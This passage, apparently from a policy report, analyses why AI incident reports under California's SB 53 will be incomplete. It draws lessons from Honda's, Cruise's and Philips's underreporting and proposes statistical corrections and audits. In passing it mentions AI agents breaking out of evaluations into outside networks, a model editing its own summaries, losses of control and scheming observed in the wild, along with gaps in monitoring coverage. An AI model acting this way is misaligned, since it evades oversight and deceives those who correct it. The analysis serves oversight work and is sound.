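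The lack of any lasting effect is easier to explain. Once the auditors left, a large university again faced less than a 1 percent chance of an audit in any given year, and the maximum fine was $35,000 per violation. Many colleges, especially small ones, often reported no sexual assaults, and Yung said the usual assumption seemed to be that nothing was wrong.

A regulator could not easily repeat Yung's test on an AI developer, because there would be too few reports. If a developer files five reports in an average year and the number varies by chance, it will file seven or more in about one year in four without any change in its behaviour. A rise from five to seven during an audit, about the size of the rise Yung found, would therefore not prove that the audit had changed the developer's reporting.

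### Honda and the written claim

Honda's case is the closest match to a frontier developer's position because a single large company decided for 11 years which of its own events met a legal definition, and lawyers then reviewed its files.

The TREAD Act of 2000 requires carmakers to send quarterly "early warning" reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which uses them to look for defects. A carmaker must list each death or injury for which it has received a written claim, or a written notice alleging that a defect caused the harm. It does not have to list complaints made only by telephone, or incidents in vehicles more than ten years old.

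In January 2015 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) announced that Honda had failed to report 1,729 death and injury claims between 2003 and 2014. Honda (2014) said it had reported 1,144. By these figures, Honda reported about 40 percent of its claims.

Honda's sworn *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014) attributes 431 of the missing claims to faults in data entry and software, and the other 1,298 to a narrow reading of the rule.

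Klein (2014), in *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting*, traces the first cause to a date box that staff left blank. Honda's law department opened a file for each serious complaint in a computer system that had one box for the date of an oral claim and another for the date of a written claim. When the reporting duty began, programmers wrote code that passed a file on to the reporting office only if the written-claim box held a date. Many complaints started with a phone call. A letter often followed and made the event reportable, but the administrative staff did not go back and fill in the written-claim date, because they didn't know that reporting depended on it. Neither the office's 2007 manual nor its 2011 revision explained this.

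A second software fault was similar. Honda sorted complaints using hundreds of detailed codes, which the programmers had matched to about 20 federal categories. The code for a lack of anti-lock brakes had a match, but the general heading "brakes" did not. If staff chose the general heading, the file stayed in the law department and the complaint went unreported.

Ashley Parham died in a 2009 crash in which her airbag's inflator, made by Takata, ruptured. Honda gave the regulator, NHTSA, the details that September in a list of ruptured inflators, but left her death out of its early warning report for the same quarter because nobody had filled in the written-claim box. As a result, the death was missing from the database meant to reveal patterns in such deaths.

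Honda staff had detected and recorded these 431 events, but the information was lost before it reached the people who filed the reports. Nobody had decided that the events fell below the threshold. A frontier developer that draws its reports from an incident-tracking system can fail in the same way. If its lawyers see only tickets marked "external impact", and engineers treat that box as optional, the company can miss reportable events even if nobody misreads the law.

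### One verb and 1,298 claims

The other missing claims resulted from how Honda interpreted the word "notice". The rule defines a notice as a document that a manufacturer "receives" from someone other than NHTSA. If a driver phoned Honda about an injury and Honda's investigator then obtained the police report, Honda did not count the report as a notice, because its own employee had gone to get it. Honda said it had understood the rule to concern information from customers and their representatives.

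This reading has some basis in the text, and Klein found nothing to suggest Honda adopted it to hide a particular defect. But it meant that even after Honda investigated an oral complaint and learned more about the crash, it owed no individual report, however serious a crash the police report described. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the December 2014 settlement, Honda acknowledged that its interpretation had "incorrectly excluded" some of these documents.

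Honda had reported 1,144 of 1,575 events, or 73 percent, on its own reading, but 40 percent on the broader reading. The facts in the files were the same, so the 33-point difference came from the choice of definition. The lower figure may be a little harsh, because Klein's reviewers treated any outside document suggesting that the vehicle had caused an injury as an allegation of a defect, and they resolved doubts in favour of reporting. No court ever ruled on the borderline cases.

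Several phrases in SB 53, such as "loss of control" and "materially increased catastrophic risk", could leave incidents unreported if a company reads them narrowly, as with "receives". A company applies its reading to every event, so one early decision by its lawyers can remove most of a category from its reports for years. Honest staff who follow the company's policy won't notice a mistake in any individual file.

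### How the gap came out

A Honda employee suspected in 2011 that a date code was affecting the reports, but apparently nobody followed up. In December 2011 Honda gave NHTSA a list of the deaths and injuries it knew of from ruptured Takata inflators. Two NHTSA employees looked for the same incidents in the early warning reports Honda had filed and found about half a dozen missing.

Honda quickly explained two of the gaps by the age of the vehicles and promised to look into the rest. In early 2012 its law department told staff to enter every injury claim as a written one, which largely fixed the date problem. Nobody had discovered the unmatched codes, so those continued to block files. Staff also pulled just over 100 files that had neither date and sent them for review. Honda then failed to report back to NHTSA. Klein could not establish why, but suggests that the people who knew more was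 needed may each have thought somebody else was dealing with it.

The full count came only after Honda commissioned Klein's audit in September 2014. Honda told NHTSA of the problem in October, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) dates the formal investigation from 30 October. Honda supplied the total of 1,729 on 24 November, 34 months after NHTSA's first question and 11 years after the reporting duty began.

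Klein argues that the data-entry failures were not deliberate. The same boxes were left blank in files on pressure washers, outboard motors and other products that Honda had no duty to report on. The unreported claims were spread across models roughly in line with sales and covered many kinds of fault, and most of the injuries appeared to be minor. About 42 percent of the claims in the first review were about airbags that had not inflated. Honda had already told NHTSA about the Takata ruptures among the unreported claims, through the separate airbag investigation.

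This is good evidence that Honda's staff did not set out to conceal one dangerous defect, although Klein's firm was hardly neutral, since it was already working for Honda under a general engagement. The evidence is less relevant to the two and a half years when Honda knew its reports had gaps but did not tell the regulator how large they were. Honda itself said it "lacked the urgency needed to correct its problems". *Behind the Honda $70 Million Fine*, by the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, argues that the fine matters less than the longstanding systemic problems behind it.

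Honda paid $70 million, half for not reporting death and injury claims and half for leaving out several kinds of warranty claim. Each half was the maximum that Congress allowed for a related series of violations. The first half works out at about $20,000 for each unreported death or injury claim. Adding a row to a quarterly report costs a carmaker very little, so Honda saved almost nothing on filing by leaving the claims out. Any large cost of reporting them would have come from a recall that the extra reports helped to bring about.

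To take the decision away from staff, Honda said it would now report every death or injury file that its law department opened, whether the claim was written or oral, as long as the event otherwise qualified. This goes beyond what the law requires and accepts some overreporting so that staff have fewer judgements to make. It works for Honda because extra injury reports do little harm in a large database. If an AI developer sent Cal OES every ticket about an agent's misbehaviour, the few that mattered would be hard to find.

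### Checking the repair

The settlement also required outside audits. Deloitte's *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability and Documentation (TREAD) Reporting Process Assessment* (2015) found that Honda had substantially put its new procedures in place. But managers had not checked the reporting database against a third party's list of the company's lawsuits, the kind of comparison that had first exposed the problem. Some of Honda's internal codes also still did not seem to match the federal ones consistently.

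Six months later, Deloitte's second *Reporting Process Assessment* (2016) reported significant improvement and only a small number of mismatched codes. Both assessments covered procedures and controls, relied on what Honda supplied, and did not examine whether the underlying incident data were accurate. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2016 and noted that the closure was not a finding on how Honda had performed under the settlement. Honda had improved its process, but the audits give no new completeness figure to compare with the earlier 40 percent.

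In June 2015 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2015) found that NHTSA's processes could not ensure complete and accurate safety data, partly because the agency gave manufacturers too little guidance on what to report. In testimony to the Senate, the office added that NHTSA lacked effective procedures for verifying the reports. One of its 17 recommendations, listed by Automotive Fleet, was that NHTSA expand its checks on whether manufacturers' data were complete. NHTSA had therefore required reports for more than a decade without any routine way to notice missing ones. Cal OES is in a weaker position because it has no power to question developers.

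### Philips, Cruise and Tesla

Three other companies had trouble with the content or timing of their reports, or with judging events one at a time.

Makers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it recurred. Philips sold breathing machines containing sound-dampening foam that could break down into particles that users might inhale. It received thousands of complaints over about a decade and reported few of them to the FDA before recalling the machines in June 2021. An FDA inspection later that year examined the company's complaint files. Philips said that it had assessed the complaints case by case. This is a natural way to apply the rule, but it misses patterns that appear only across many complaints, since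 a single complaint about degraded foam can look like a worn part. Revealing such patterns is much of the purpose of a reporting system. In April 2024 a court-approved settlement restricted the company's sales of new machines in the United States until it met the FDA's conditions.

In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report such crashes quickly, but Cruise's first reports described the collision and left out the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive. Employees had tried to show regulators the video and relied on it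 to convey what had happened. California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

In a count of filings, the Cruise crash would appear fully reported. Cal OES will have the same problem, because SB 53 asks for only a short, plain description. For example, "Agents obtained unauthorised network access during an evaluation" would be true of the Hugging Face intrusion but would omit the break-in.

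NHTSA's order required Tesla to report certain crashes involving its driver-assistance systems within one or five days of learning of them. In August 2025 the agency opened an inquiry because many of Tesla's reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla said that a fault in its data collection, since fixed, had caused the delays. Like Honda's explanation, this is plausible because automated systems can fail without anyone noticing. NHTSA could detect the late reports because each gave the date of the crash, but it could not have used this method to detect a crash that Tesla never reported.

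### What the files can and cannot show

All four companies had the missing facts in their own records, and in three cases an unrelated crisis or comparison led someone to look. Honda's gap surfaced through a dangerous airbag, Philips's through a recall, and Cruise's through a video of an injured woman. Companies whose products caused no scandal did not get this scrutiny, so the exposed cases are a poor guide to how often companies misreport. They probably overstate the share of companies with serious gaps, because investigators go where they already have suspicions. They may also understate how bad the worst cases are, because a company that hides an event well leaves less evidence for a regulator to notice.

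The number of exposed cases also depends on how hard the regulator tries to find them. The Department of Transportation said NHTSA imposed more in civil penalties in 2014 than in the previous 43 years combined. The 2014 penalties included $3.5 million from Ferrari, also for failing to submit early warning reports. The increase probably reflects stricter enforcement rather than less honest carmakers. Safety Research & Strategies (2015) claims to have found two manufacturers with unfiled death and injury claims as early as February 2013, and says it had to sue the government to learn what officials had done about them.

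Even a thorough audit covers only part of the record. Klein's reviewers read about 2,300 files and found three quarters of them reportable on the broader reading. They could do this because the law department kept a file on every serious complaint, usually on paper in a warehouse. They would have missed any injury that a caller mentioned but nobody wrote down. Their list also left out minor injuries reported only by phone to the customer relations department. At an AI developer, an audit could similarly miss incidents in runs that no monitor checked or in logs that the company has since deleted.

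The reviewers also searched for known faults, using a list drawn from files with a blank date or an unmatched code, and each new pass turned up exceptions. They discovered late that the list omitted motor scooters, and that it missed some files because staff had filled in their dates between 2012 and 2014. They could not locate five files. Klein warns that deciding whether a brief, vague file contains a notice of injury is partly subjective, and that reviewers sometimes worked well into the evening to meet a deadline. A review of an AI company's incident tickets would probably be harder, because the reviewers would have to judge what a model was doing as well as what a customer said.

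An audit's scope matters as much as the effort put into it. Honda's first auditors answered to its lawyers, and the later ones did not check the incident data. The outside evaluators at OpenAI worked within similar limits. A regulator that wants to measure how complete a company's reports are would have to set the audit's terms itself and have auditors judge a random sample of tickets without seeing how the company classified them.

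A cheaper test would catch failures like Honda's. An auditor could enter a few invented incidents into the developer's ticket system, worded as an engineer would word them, and see which ones reached the person responsible for filing. If someone had tried this at Honda in 2003 with a complaint that began as a phone call and became a letter, they would have found the blank box in the first quarter.

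## How these errors distort totals, trends and comparisons

For 11 years, Honda reported only about 40 percent of its injury claims, so anyone comparing it with another carmaker was comparing that fraction with an unknown share of the other company's claims. Totals of AI incidents will have the same problem, starting with the yearly summary that Cal OES must give the Legislature on 1 January 2027. How inaccurate they are will depend on where each developer loses its reports.

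### A formula for the number of reports

If a developer has *N* reportable events in a year, the state can expect to receive

*R* = *N* × *d* × *k* × *f* reports.

Here *d* covers both detecting an event and passing it on to the people who classify it. As before, *k* is the share of those events that the company classifies as reportable, and *f* is the share of those that it files. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but longer chain for public databases, in which a harm has to pass six filters to be included and the biases at these filters "compound multiplicatively".

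Multiplying the shares is exact as long as each one is a share of the events that passed the previous step, but every term in the formula depends on an assumption.

Using *N* assumes that people agree on what counts as one event. Lemieux and Abouzeid count a documented departure from a rule, by one agent or a coordinated group, as one incident, and don't count repetitions separately. By that definition, the OpenAI model that edited its own summaries 27 times would probably add one incident to the total, whereas a developer that counted every edit would add 27. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, records a malware campaign once, however many victims it had.

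*d* is an average over events that vary greatly in visibility, and it is distinct from monitoring coverage. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. A company that monitors a fifth of its activity could therefore detect more than a fifth of its events, or less than a fifth if its monitors miss events in the activity they check.

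Using *k* assumes that each event has a correct classification under the law, but Honda and its auditors read the same rule differently. Using *f* assumes that every event is equally likely to reach the regulator once the company has classified it, but a developer that weighs the drawbacks of filing against the risk of exposure will be more likely to report some events than others.

### Two invented developers

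Suppose developers A and B run the same number of agents on similar work, and both report every event they classify as reportable. A has 40 reportable events in a year, detects 80 percent of them and classifies half of those as reportable, so it files 16 reports. B has 100 reportable events, detects 20 percent and classifies 30 percent of those as reportable, so it files six. The state receives 22 reports for 140 events. A looks less safe than B because it files almost three times as many reports, although it has fewer than half as many events.

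The table changes one or two things at a time and recalculates the total.

| Change from the first year | True events | Reports from A | Reports from B | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| B detects 60% of its events instead of 20% | 140 | 16 | 18 | 34 (up 55%) |
| B detects 60% and also halves its events | 90 | 16 | 9 | 25 (up 14%) |
| A's lawyers classify a quarter of detected events as reportable instead of half | 140 | 8 | 6 | 14 (down 36%) |
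| Customers move from B to A, and 40 events move with them | 140 | 32 | About 4 | About 36 (up 62%) |

In the third row, the number of events falls by more than a third, but the reported total rises. In the other rows, the reported total changes a lot even though the number of events stays the same.

### Totals and trends

Treating 22 reports as 22 events understates the number of events by a factor of more than six. Overreporting can inflate the total. If A and B also filed 118 reports on trivial malfunctions, the total would be exactly 140, but only 22 would describe events that met the threshold. California's total may also include voluntary filings, because SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold, according to the text at Counsel Stack.

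The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55 percent increase, as large as the rise in the table's second row. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which reports these counts, links the growth to wider use of AI. But people may also have become more eager to submit incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that press attention will inflate the database's counts when AI is in the news, and that coverage will thin out as AI failures become routine. It suggests that the growing underreporting is probably much the stronger effect, in which case the true rise was steeper than 55 percent.

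The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute helps fund, tracks posts on X about AI systems that defy or deceive their users. It logged more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*, a Croatian news report. Agents may have misbehaved more in July, or users may have been more likely to post about misbehavior because the Hugging Face attack was in the news that month. A count of posts can't separate these two causes.

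Mengesha and colleagues describe a case in which reported incidents rose while the underlying risk probably fell. They examined how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, when people in the US turned to them for support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's figures on its users and its models' answers, they estimated 2.4 million such failures in 4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million in 12 million conversations in 2025. On these estimates, failures rose by two thirds, but the failure rate fell from about 60 to 33 percent. The estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and under the researchers' model the probability that use rose while the failure rate fell is only 59 percent.

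If a source's bias is the same in both years, it cancels out of the comparison. If A and B had each kept reporting the same share of their events, and the split of events between them had not changed, a 55 percent rise in reports would have meant a 55 percent rise in events. This is a good reason to prefer trends to totals. But constant shares within each company aren't enough. In the last row of the table, the total rises by 62 percent only because events moved to the company that reports a larger share of them.

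The shares aren't likely to stay constant either. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all tool-using runs of its most capable models, and New York's reporting duty begins the day California's first summary is due. In September Newsom asked state agencies how to extend California's duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). If the Legislature agrees, reports will jump in the first year of the new rule even if the models' behavior doesn't change. Cal OES could keep the years comparable by continuing to count the old category separately.

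Timing causes a smaller error. Each yearly summary covers the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous summary, so an escape that happened in May, was discovered in October and was reviewed in January would count towards the following year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses a method from epidemiology that estimates how long reports usually take to arrive and then reconstructs when the events happened. Cal OES could do the same, because each filing gives the date of the incident, but it is likely to have far too few filings.

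Small totals also vary by chance. If the underlying rate of reports had stayed the same and the state had received 56 reports over two years, a split between the years at least as uneven as 22 and 34 would occur about one time in seven.

### Rankings and the mix of incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* states, "Counts track who publishes." Its largest block of records comes from one independent research site, and companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI may well have had more failures than its rivals, but it also had roughly 850 million weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, and incident databases that rely on press coverage over-represent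 large, English-speaking companies.

The public can't rank developers from California's anonymised summaries, but officials could. SB 53 allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to pass individual reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government. A legislator who saw 16 reports from A and six from B might call the wrong company to a hearing.

Dividing by activity only partly corrects the comparison. Suppose A's agents made one million runs and B's made ten million. A then has 40 events per million runs and B has ten, so A's true rate is four times B's. The reported rates are 16 and 0.6 per million, which makes A's rate look about 27 times B's. The reported rates rank the two developers correctly but overstate the ratio between them nearly sevenfold.

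Rankings could also discourage monitoring. In the table's second row, B triples its detection rate and goes from six reports to 18, overtaking A. The ranking is now correct, since B does have more events, but B's public record would look three times worse even though B is the only company that improved anything.

Uneven reporting also distorts the mix of incident types. Suppose 30 of the 140 events had an outside victim and 110 stayed inside the two companies, and the developers reported 15 of the 30 and seven of the 110. Events with outside victims would then make up 68 percent of the reports but only 21 percent of the events. A regulator who based priorities on the reports would spend heavily on keeping agents off the internet and too little on models that deceive their own developers.

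Some of this bias comes from SB 53 itself, since three of the four clauses in its definition of an incident require harm. Public sources have the same bias for other reasons. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident records favour acute, legally visible and alarming events over slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for deceptive AI behaviour in posts on X, notes that professional programmers often can't share what they saw because their employers' work is confidential.

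Voluntary publication can shift the mix the other way. Most of the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic alone disclosed in 2026 happened in training or inside the company. Combining those disclosures with California's filings would produce a mix that depended on how many records came from each channel and could be wrong in either direction.

### Reading a zero

Cal OES's first summary could contain no incidents. That might be accurate, because few events in 2026 are known to have met such a narrow definition. It might equally mean that developers did not report incidents that qualified.

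A year without reports is stronger evidence of few events when completeness is higher, and completeness is 40 percent for A and 6 percent for B. If A had ten reportable events in a year and each had a 40 percent chance of reaching the state, the chance that none did would be about 0.6 percent. For B, it would be 54 percent. With 95 percent confidence, a year without reports rules out an underlying rate above about eight events a year for A, but only rates above 50 for B.

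Mengesha and colleagues say that one of the main problems with raw incident counts is that missing data is read as an absence of harm. They recommend that analysts not classify a trend when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has the missing-data problem in its own index of AI harm. One component counts reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house, and it has none for 2023. A zero like that may reflect how an organisation sorted its reports as easily as a year without abuse. Cal OES could follow the advice to abstain by writing "no reports received" and stating that it has no estimate of the number of events.

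### Why readers cannot correct an anonymised total

A reader who sees only the total of 22 cannot work out the eight unknowns behind it, four for each developer. The total would be the same if the two companies had 22 events between them and reported every one.

Even with better information about the companies, readers can't estimate the total number of events well if the summary doesn't show who filed each report. Suppose companies A and B publish detection shares of 80 and 20 percent, and readers know that both classify and file perfectly. If all 22 reports came from A, there were about 28 events. If they all came from B, there were 110. The range is fourfold even under these generous assumptions. Cal OES knows which company sent each report, but it doesn't know the detection shares it would need to do the calculation.

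These errors matter more because there are so few developers. In a system with thousands of reporters, one careless hospital or doctor hardly changes the national figure, and an audit of a few hundred gives a fair estimate of the rest. In the example, A supplies 73 percent of the reports, so a single memo from A's lawyers can cut the total by a third.

Including more developers would not remove the bias. Errors average out when they are independent and some run high while others run low. Suppose 20 developers report between 10 and 50 percent of their incidents, with an average of 30 percent. The variation around that average would largely cancel, leaving the pooled total near 30 percent of the true number. With 200 developers, the total would be even closer to 30 percent, so about 70 percent of incidents would still be missing.

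Frontier developers have many reasons to err in the same direction. They apply the same vague phrases, face the same small fine in California, and worry about the same bad press. They also watch one another, so if one company adopts a narrow reading without consequences, others may follow. In Europe, a heavy fine could push them all to report trivial events. In either place, the errors would be biased in one direction, so collecting more reports under the same rules would make the total look more reliable without correcting it.

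### What would make the data correctable

If the state knew that B detects 20 percent of its events and classifies 30 percent of those as reportable, it could also use the formula in reverse, dividing B's six reports by 0.2 × 0.3 to get the original 100 events. Even if it knew only that detection lay between 15 and 25 percent and classification between 20 and 40 percent, it could estimate that B had between 60 and 200 events, which is imprecise but far better than taking the six reports as the total.

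SB 53's form collects nothing that would support this calculation. Six additions would help, at very different prices.

**Run counts and monitoring coverage.** Developers could state how many agent runs they made in each kind of use and what share they checked. Large developers could include these figures in the summaries of internal risk assessments that they already send Cal OES every three months, according to National Law Review. California's records of the miles driven by driverless cars are a precedent. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses them to turn crash counts into rates. No such records exist for deepfakes, so the paper has to estimate use from the popularity of software on GitHub. Reporting run counts would take little extra work, because companies already count runs to manage their computing. They may object that the numbers reveal how much business they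 do, although the exemption from public records law should cover much of that.

Dividing the number of incidents found by the share of runs checked gives a reliable total only if the developer chose those runs at random and its monitors catch the incidents in them. A single overall coverage percentage would have hidden the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, so developers have to report coverage separately for training, evaluation, internal work and customer use.

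Incident report forms could ask whether a monitor, an employee, a customer, a victim or a journalist noticed the event first, which would take about a minute to answer. Scaling up a count by monitoring coverage makes sense only for events that monitors caught, and Cal OES could also use the answers to decide which filings to leave out of a capture-recapture estimate. The European Commission's template already asks for the date of detection separately from the start and end of the incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues. However, a company would rather credit its own monitors than its victim. There can also be more than one answer, as in the Hugging Face case, where an internal alert, stored credentials and the victim's own investigation all played a part. The form should therefore accept several answers, each with a date that an auditor can compare with emails and tickets.

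A log of events judged not reportable would let the state estimate *k*. Suppose B's log has 200 entries, of which B wrongly rejected 14. A reviewer who reads 50 at random will find three or four mistakes on average and can infer about 14 in the whole log. Writing each entry might take B's staff an hour, but the larger burden is legal risk, because each entry is a dated record that the company knew of an event, and a plaintiff could ask for it. Engineers might learn to close tickets before a lawyer sees them, which would raise *k* and lower *d* without producing any more reports. A rule protecting good-faith entries from penalties would reduce that temptation, but it would have to cover private lawsuits too to remove the temptation entirely.

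Independent reviewers could read a random sample of agent transcripts, as physicians did with hospital records. *Scheming in the wild* concludes that nobody can determine the true rate of scheming behaviour without developers' internal monitoring data, and random sampling is the most direct way to use such data. But when events are rare, reviewers have to read a great many transcripts. If B's 100 events are scattered over ten million runs, they would have to read about 300,000 transcripts to find about three events. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 people working for a year.

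Sampling the riskiest work more heavily reduces the review time needed. If half of the events occur in the 100,000 runs where agents have hacking tools or internet access, reviewing 6,000 transcripts from that group would take 500 hours and find three events on average. Another AI model could screen the transcripts first, but it would miss the same events as the developer's monitors if it had the same blind spots. Customers' privacy is another obstacle. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from data that a company has anonymised. Reviewers could start with training and evaluation runs, which mostly involve no customers and produced the worst known incidents of 2026.

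An auditor can plant 50 invented events in a developer's logs and count how many lead to a report. The share that do measures detection and classification together, but not filing, because someone has to intercept the reports before they reach the state. If three of the 50 events planted in B's logs lead to reports, completeness is about 6 percent, and B's six real reports imply about 100 real events. But three out of 50 is compatible with any rate from 1 to 17 percent, so the number of real events could be between 35 and nearly 500.

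Planting fake incidents in the ticket system takes little effort, but it tests only what happens after detection. Planting them in live logs also tests the monitors, but it risks real disruption. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, a convincing fake could halt a training run. Auditors can also only invent failures they can imagine, so the results will tend to be too favourable for unfamiliar failures.

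A lower reporting threshold with less detail per report has the most political support. California's recommendations of 18 November include expanded incident reporting and independent verification throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A definition that an engineer can apply without a lawyer, such as an agent leaving its test environment, would raise *k* and produce enough reports to support some statistics. If OpenAI had spent ten minutes on a short form for each of its 80 or so losses of control, the forms would have taken less than two working days in total.

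The burden on the receiving agency could be heavier, as Sidhu and colleagues warn, particularly if staff have to read every report. They propose machine-readable forms that ask at first only for what a reporter can reasonably provide, with each answer marked as known, estimated or unknown. Later reports would carry the same identification number. Cal OES could then count all the short reports by machine and read a sample. But a lower threshold would not change *d*. B would still miss 80 percent of its events, so a larger total would still have to be presented with the run counts and coverage figures.

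No single addition supplies every term. Coverage figures and transcript checks give evidence about detection, the log of rejected events gives evidence about classification, and planted events test both. Developers could be asked now for run counts, discovery routes and a log, which take little effort to provide. Transcript checks probably require a new law or a developer's consent.

### Warnings and statistics

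Defenders of incident reporting can reply that counting was never its main purpose. Estimating how often failures happen requires a complete or at least correctable record, but one well-described event is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The best evidence for this view comes from 2026. After the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic didn't need an incident rate to decide to search its old evaluation runs, where it eventually found four intrusions of its own.

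Incomplete reporting also weakens warnings, though less than it weakens totals. Suppose five developers act independently and share a flaw that causes one event at each. If each event has a 40 percent chance of reaching the regulator, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent. If each has a 6 percent chance, it is 27 percent. Reporting that is useless for statistics can therefore still give a regulator good warnings, but very poor reporting fails at both. Warnings are scarcest for events that no outsider sees, because those are the least likely to be reported.

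Warnings and statistics call for different kinds of incident report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that the high-level information in most public databases is good enough to sort incidents into broad classes, but that finding a cause takes much more information, such as whether the instructions given to human raters during training led to a bias. Sidhu and colleagues make the same distinction between reconstructing one incident and analysing many, and note that experts disagree about which of these a report is for. A few events described in great detail may be enough for a warning, but to produce a statistic the regulator needs a few facts about every event and about the runs in which nothing happened.

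A reporting system could collect both counts and causes by requiring a short form for every event and a full investigation of the few that matter most. SB 53's "short and plain statement" is too brief to establish a cause, and its form doesn't collect the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they aren't required to.

The law's route for passing on warnings is also slow. It lets officials share individual reports with other parts of government but does not mention other developers. Unless an official or the reporting company discloses the flaw, a developer with the same flaw may first learn of it from the yearly summary. A report that Cal OES reviews in January 2027, just after the first summary, might not appear in a summary until January 2028.
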